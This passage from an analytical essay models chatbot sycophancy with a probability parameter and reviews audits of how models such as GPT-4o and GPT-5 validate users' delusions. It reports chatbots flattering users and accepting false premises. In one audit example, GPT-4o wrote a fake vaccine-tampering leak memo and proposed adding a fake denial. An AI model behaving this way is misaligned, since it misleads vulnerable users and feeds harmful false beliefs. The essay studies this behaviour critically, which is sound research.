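A better measurement would be to have two users with opposite opinions ask a chatbot the same question. In the model, a user who says vaccines are dangerous hears an alarming claim with probability π + 0.4(1 − π), and a user who says they are safe hears one with probability 0.4(1 − π), so the difference between the two probabilities is π.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions allows a rough version of this calculation. About 62% of their ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it, a difference of 24 percentage points. That would make π about 0.24, well below the range that Chandra and colleagues cite. But this estimate assumes that a flattering chatbot can invent supporting evidence. For a factual sycophant with two data points to choose from, the difference would be 0.48π, so the same 24 points would imply a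 π of 0.5.

In SycEval, chatbots changed their answers from wrong to right much more often than from right to wrong. Training a chatbot simply to stand by its answers would therefore prevent some of the harmful changes but also lose some of the more common helpful ones. Users need a chatbot that responds to the quality of an objection and ignores how much the user seems to want agreement.

### Tests of newer chatbots

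Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, audited two versions of ChatGPT in 56 conversations of twenty turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and raised subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, grandiose ideas and homemade physics. Two research assistants graded every reply. On the ChatGPT website, where most people use the chatbot, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

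That average does not imply a π close to 1, because it weights each instance by its strength, from 1 to 3, and a single reply can contain several instances. One strongly sycophantic reply in every three would produce the same average.

The audit found large differences between settings that are supposed to be equivalent. ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface that researchers normally use as it did on the website. When another researcher tested ChatGPT-5 through that interface in August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones about ten to one, but when Kirgis and colleagues did so in October 2025, helpful behaviours led by a similar margin. A value of π measured for a named model may therefore be out of date within weeks, or wrong for the version that people use.

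In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages, each up to twenty messages long, from real users' donated chat logs and asked newer models to reply at every point where the original chatbot had replied. Another model then judged whether each reply showed the harmful behaviour for which the researchers had picked the passage.

| Source of the replies | Sycophantic behaviours | Delusional behaviours |
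|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 62.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o did much better the second time partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen passages where the chatbot behaved badly, and a new response to the same passage will usually be milder. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or stored memories that the test left out. The fairest measure of progress is therefore the change from the second row to the fourth, in which delusional behaviour falls by more than two thirds and sycophancy by about two fifths. Developers have since released newer models.

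A chatbot with a low sycophancy score can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the lowest sycophancy score but discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies that called for it, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

### Does sycophancy stay constant?

Moore and colleagues also tested how a model's behaviour changes when it is given more of the earlier conversation. For every hundred messages they added, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and expressions of closeness to the user by about 6, while attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4. The effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates adjust for how often the earlier replies had already shown the same behaviour.

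On this evidence, a constant π may describe fairly well how often a chatbot flatters the user, but poorly how readily it goes along with a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) is broadly consistent with this. In its simulated conversations, a chatbot's failure to intervene followed from how many of the user's premises it had gradually accepted, not from how much it validated her feelings. This kind of commitment builds up, as self-consistency does in the chat logs, but the constant-π bot has no such commitment.

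Other tests found the opposite trend in some models. 404 Media describes a comparison of five models in which the safer ones, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the chats went on. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro performed worst. In the audit, ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help more often towards the end of a conversation, while ChatGPT-4o did so most often at turn four and then less and less. It isn't clear why longer conversations made GPT-5.4 worse in one test when the earlier GPT-5.2 seems to have improved in another, but the tests used different conversations.

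The models with changing sycophancy, described earlier, mostly consider a rising rate. If the rate falls, the timing matters a lot. Suppose a naive user has just reached 99% confidence in a falsehood when the bot becomes completely impartial. Its replies would then favour the truth six times in ten, so her balance of claims would move back by one step every five rounds. She would need about sixty rounds to return to even odds, and few real conversations last that long. Caution in the first few replies would do far more good, because those replies determine the outcome of most simulated conversations.

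All of these tests examine only the chatbot's responses, not how a real user would react to them. In *DelusionEval*, the user's next message is the one she sent to the original chatbot, regardless of what the new model has just said. In the audit, Kimi K2, playing the user, accepted advice to call a crisis line, then said it was in an ambulance and later at a hospital, while continuing to chat. A real user might have argued, left, or changed her mind.

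### How improbable beliefs take hold

The simulations differ most from the records in the user's initial belief. The simulated user starts out undecided, while many real delusions would have seemed absurd to the user at first.

In the model, a user who thinks an outlandish idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true hardly ever voices it. A bot that always flatters her therefore agrees with her doubts, and her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the idea is far below one in a trillion. Taken literally, the model implies that the most sycophantic chatbot is the best protection against believing something absurd, which appears to conflict with the chat logs.

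In the logs, people often reached such beliefs from an ordinary starting point. One participant asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, accepted a mistaken explanation from the chatbot, concluded that he or she had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot supplied a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

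In one example from the audit, after a conversation about cold storage and barcodes, ChatGPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vaccine vials. After writing the memo, the chatbot said it "looks and reads like a real internal leak" and suggested adding a fake official denial. As well as supporting a claim the user had made, the chatbot supplied the next one, along with something that looked like evidence.

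The original model can accommodate this if the user faces a chain of claims, each of which seems fairly plausible once she has accepted the one before. Suppose there are 27 false claims, and she gives each a 77% chance of being true when she comes to it. At the outset, she would have given the whole chain less than one chance in a thousand of being true. If the bot always flatters her, she has a 97.4% chance of becoming 99% sure of any one claim. If she treats each claim as settled once she is that sure, her chance of accepting all 27 is about 49%.

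An impartial bot would get the user past the first claim only 2.6% of the time. The full chain would take at least 243 replies, nine for each claim. That is a small fraction of the roughly 20,000 messages the average participant donated.

This calculation goes beyond what Chandra and colleagues simulated, and its result depends heavily on how plausible each step seems. At 60% per claim, a chain of 14 would be about as improbable at the outset, and she would accept all of it only about 1.5% of the time. The danger then depends less on how often the chatbot flatters her than on how well it can propose a next step that feels reasonable. Mehta and colleagues' data can't show how often this happens, because a message that repeats an earlier delusion gets the same label as one that adds a stranger claim.
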